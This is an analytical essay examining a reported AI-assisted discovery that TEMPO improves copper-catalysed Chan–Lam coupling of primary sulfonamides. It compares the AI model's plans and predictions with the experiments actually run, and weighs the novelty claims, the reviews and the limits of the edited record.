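The final recorded plan differs a good deal from the first screen.

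| | Last recorded plan | First screen |
|---|---|---|
| Boronic acids × sulfonamides | 50 × 10 = 500 pairs | 8 × 12 = 96 pairs |
| Sets of conditions | 10 | 53 |
| Reactions | 5,000 | 5,088 |
| Copper | 1 mol%, with controls at 2 and 20 mol% | 10, 20 or 40 mol% |
| Main solvents | DMSO and water | DMA with dioxane or diglyme |
| Base | cesium fluoride, with 2,6-lutidine in one control | potassium carbonate, cesium fluoride or 2,6-lutidine |
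| Added oxidants | 6 | 10 |
| TEMPO | 0.2 equivalents when last specified | 1 equivalent |
| Sulfonamide concentration | 20 millimolar | 14 millimolar |
| Temperature | 55 °C | 60 °C |

Some of these changes have a published explanation. The chemists changed the solvent because they were worried about using dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) with strong oxidants. The model had identified part of this problem, but it proposed dropping hydrogen peroxide and keeping DMSO. The team instead replaced DMSO and tested hydrogen peroxide. Limited solubility explains the lower concentration, and the 2025 survey, which supplied the starting conditions, may account for the bases and the larger amounts of copper.

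Rzymkowski and colleagues do not explain why they used fewer molecules. One likely reason is that 96 pairs fill a 96-well plate exactly. Using a fifth of the pairs also suited the question, because it let the team test five times as many sets of conditions in about the same number of reactions.

The change in copper loading changed the hypothesis being tested. GPT-5.4's original question was whether air reoxidises copper too slowly at loadings of 1 mol% or less. At 1 mol%, the yield without reoxidation could be only 0.5%, so almost all the product would depend on the oxidant. The project found that TEMPO helps at ordinary copper loadings, but neither screen went below 2.5 mol%, so the original question remains open.

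The change in dose may have been just as important. At 0.2 equivalents, TEMPO could take up enough electrons for a yield of at most 10%, unless oxygen regenerated it. The model's plan relied on that regeneration, as in the oxidation of alcohols. But in the second screen, the yield generally kept rising up to 2 equivalents, ten times the planned amount. With only 0.2 equivalents, very little copper and a solvent containing water, the benefit might have been too small to notice.

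The first screen used a full equivalent of each mild oxidant, but it is unclear who chose that amount. Maria drew up the experimental grids, and OpenAI describes the change of solvent as the largest human correction. If that description is right, Maria presumably set the dose and the copper loading, and part of the credit for finding the effect belongs to those choices. In the public accounts, most of the credit goes to GPT-5.4's idea.

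### Predictions and results

The model wrote down in advance how it would interpret various outcomes, so its reasoning can be checked against the data. Its clearest rules compare TEMPO with benzoquinone and come from the eighth plan of the second phase.

| | Benzoquinone raises the yield | Benzoquinone lowers the yield |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPO raises the yield | renewal of copper is the bottleneck | no rule |
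| TEMPO lowers the yield | TEMPO is trapping radicals | no rule |

The result of the first screen fell in the upper right box, for which the model had no interpretation. The model had treated benzoquinone as a simple electron acceptor and had not planned for the possibility that it would harm the reaction, but it had considered TEMPO's possible effects on radicals, copper binding and electron transfer.

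In its ninth plan, the model predicted that NMO or benzoquinone would help pairs that suffered from slow renewal of copper. NMO made little difference, and benzoquinone made things worse. By the model's own criteria, these two results are evidence against slow renewal being the main problem, but TEMPO's success is evidence for it. A chemist who tested only NMO and benzoquinone would have concluded that mild oxidants do not help.

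Other predictions from the model held up. One was that hydrogen peroxide might turn boronic acids into phenols, and the strong oxidants did often increase oxidative deboronation. The model's proposed check on TEMPO was to compare it with extra copper. If extra copper worked as well, the reaction was merely short of catalyst, but if TEMPO worked better, the effect was specific to the oxidant. In the first screen, TEMPO with 10 mol% copper worked better than 40 mol% copper without it, which suggests a specific effect. Another of the model's criteria was that an oxidant should not count as a success if it raised the yield only along with more phenol. TEMPO met this criterion too, because the amount of phenol-type by-products fell.

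The rules therefore helped to exclude options but were a poor guide to which oxidant would work. Jastrzębski describes the model's mechanistic hypotheses as plausible but its chemical reasoning as sometimes unclear or simplistic.

Later summaries make the prediction sound more confident than it was. Byrski told Buntz that GPT-5.4 had hypothesized that mild oxidants like TEMPO would help with both yield and side products. In the preprint's introduction, Rzymkowski and colleagues say they selected TEMPO as a promising candidate because it is mild and has known effects on copper. In the record, the mild oxidants that the model predicted would help were NMO and benzoquinone, while its prediction for TEMPO was uncertain.

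### Who found it surprising

The strongest statements that TEMPO was a surprise come from people in the project. Rzymkowski and colleagues use "surprising" or "surprisingly" three times to describe TEMPO's effect. OpenAI reports that chemists found the suggestion surprising and interesting when they read the proposals, but does not name the chemists or say how many there were. Jastrzębski writes that chemists had not considered TEMPO as a systematic way to raise Chan–Lam yields.

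These statements describe two different surprises. The first is that anyone would suggest TEMPO, which is known as a radical trap and had given modest results in 2001. The second is that TEMPO worked when nine other oxidants did not. The data support the second better, since even the model that proposed the experiment had predicted that other oxidants would do well.

As evidence of novelty, Byrski cited the preprint, the outside reviews and a thorough literature search with tools such as CAS SciFinder, a standard search service for chemists. Such a search can show that no one has published a similar study, as long as the database indexes the relevant details. It is less reliable at finding an additive that appears in one row of a table, and it cannot find experiments that drug companies never published.

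Byrski says the four outside reviewers confirmed that the work was new enough to publish, and Jastrzębski says they judged it both novel and impactful. Neither OpenAI nor Molecule.one has published the reviews. In the preprint, the team thanks Timothy Cernak, Mikołaj Chromiński, Abigail Doyle and Patrick Lam for comments. These four are probably the reviewers, though the team does not say so.

If they are, it was a good choice. Lam's group tested TEMPO in 2001, and Doyle's ran the 2025 survey of primary sulfonamides, so few people were better placed to spot an inflated claim. Both also had some stake in the subject, since the new work draws attention to their own.

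Cernak, a medicinal chemist at the University of Michigan, is the only one whose opinion is public. In OpenAI's announcement he praises the "exceptionally mild conditions", the practical oxidant and the general scope, and presents the work as a demonstration of what AI and high-throughput experiments can do together. He does not say that TEMPO surprised him. He also calls it a "new reaction", which is generous for a known coupling with a known additive, and his praise for its scope seems at odds with the 60 of 96 pairs that yielded less than 30%. Buntz's article quotes only people from OpenAI and Molecule.one, so it adds no independent opinion.

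### An old additive for a new class of molecules

A skeptic could argue that there was little to discover. Lam's group had published copper, TEMPO and air as a general recipe in 2001, the standard review of the field listed TEMPO as an oxidant in 2019, and the model found the precedent. On this view, the project applied an old recipe to molecules nobody had happened to try, and ran far more reactions than usual.

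Most of this is correct, and Rzymkowski and colleagues largely concede it in the preprint. They discuss the 2001 work and do not claim to be the first to use TEMPO. They do claim the first broad test of it in Chan–Lam coupling, the first protocol with TEMPO designed for sulfonamides, and the first evidence that it improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides over air alone. They also claim the largest set of Chan–Lam reactions from a high-throughput screen, about 2.6 times the size of the 2025 survey, though its size has no bearing on whether the chemistry is new.

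The most original chemical claim is that TEMPO reduces oxidative deboronation, so less boronic acid is wasted. Chemists had thought of TEMPO as a substitute for oxygen, a role that only requires it to regenerate the copper catalyst. Nothing in the 2001 abstract or the 2019 review's discussion of oxidants suggests that it could also reduce deboronation. The claim still depends on estimated yields and an unproven mechanism.

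The skeptic also has to explain why nobody did the experiment earlier, since it needs only TEMPO and a few vials, and the products are valuable. Chemists probably expected little from it. Gandhi and colleagues, who studied primary sulfonamides more thoroughly than anyone before them, left the oxidant out of their main grid, and TEMPO had already failed in the large-scale coupling of a related sulfonamide.

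Testing TEMPO on only a few substrates could also have been misleading. In the reactions run by hand, it helped all ten electron-poor boronic acids but only one of the other four, so a chemist who tried it on one convenient electron-rich boronic acid might well have seen no benefit and dropped it. The size of the screen mattered here because the average over 96 pairs showed an effect that single examples can easily miss.

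TEMPO is best described as a neglected option that turned out to suit a difficult class of molecules. Finding this is a smaller achievement than discovering a new reaction, but chemists regularly publish and use such findings.

### The limits of the record and the reviews

OpenAI describes the record as a rewritten summary, and Jastrzębski calls it abridged. Readers therefore cannot tell what the editing removed, or whether the reasons in the text are the ones that led the model to its choices. The wording may also reflect hindsight, since OpenAI published the record after the result was known.

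The edited record contains some evidence that the editing was fair. It keeps the model's early rejection of sulfonamides, its misplaced confidence in benzoquinone and the plan that omitted TEMPO, all of which an editor trying to flatter the model would probably have cut. The model's doubts about TEMPO are also unflattering, so they are among the most believable parts of the record.

The record is much weaker evidence of how likely the model was to have the idea. GPT-5.4 generated thousands of proposals, and the record shows only the line of thought that led to the successful one. TEMPO might have appeared in hundreds of the others or in none. To find out how likely the idea was, OpenAI could run the same prompts many times and count how often TEMPO comes up. Outsiders cannot easily do this, because the record gives only the general form of the prompts.

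The record also stops before the first experiment. OpenAI says that the system analyzed the first screen and proposed the second, but there is no comparable account of that reasoning. Readers therefore cannot check who thought of testing 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, or how the model interpreted the failure of benzoquinone.

The reviewers had less than two weeks before the announcement, which is enough time for a specialist to judge whether a claim is new and whether the experiments support it, but not to repeat much of the work. A journal would have chosen its own reviewers and could have required changes before publication, such as reporting the missing yield of the matched control in the first screen.

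The record and the reviews are weak measures of surprise, because people judge it differently once they know the answer. It would have been better to ask a group of Chan–Lam specialists to rank the ten oxidants before the screen. If most had put TEMPO near the bottom, the claim that it was a surprise would rest on more than recollection. The team could still do this for its next reaction with very little effort.
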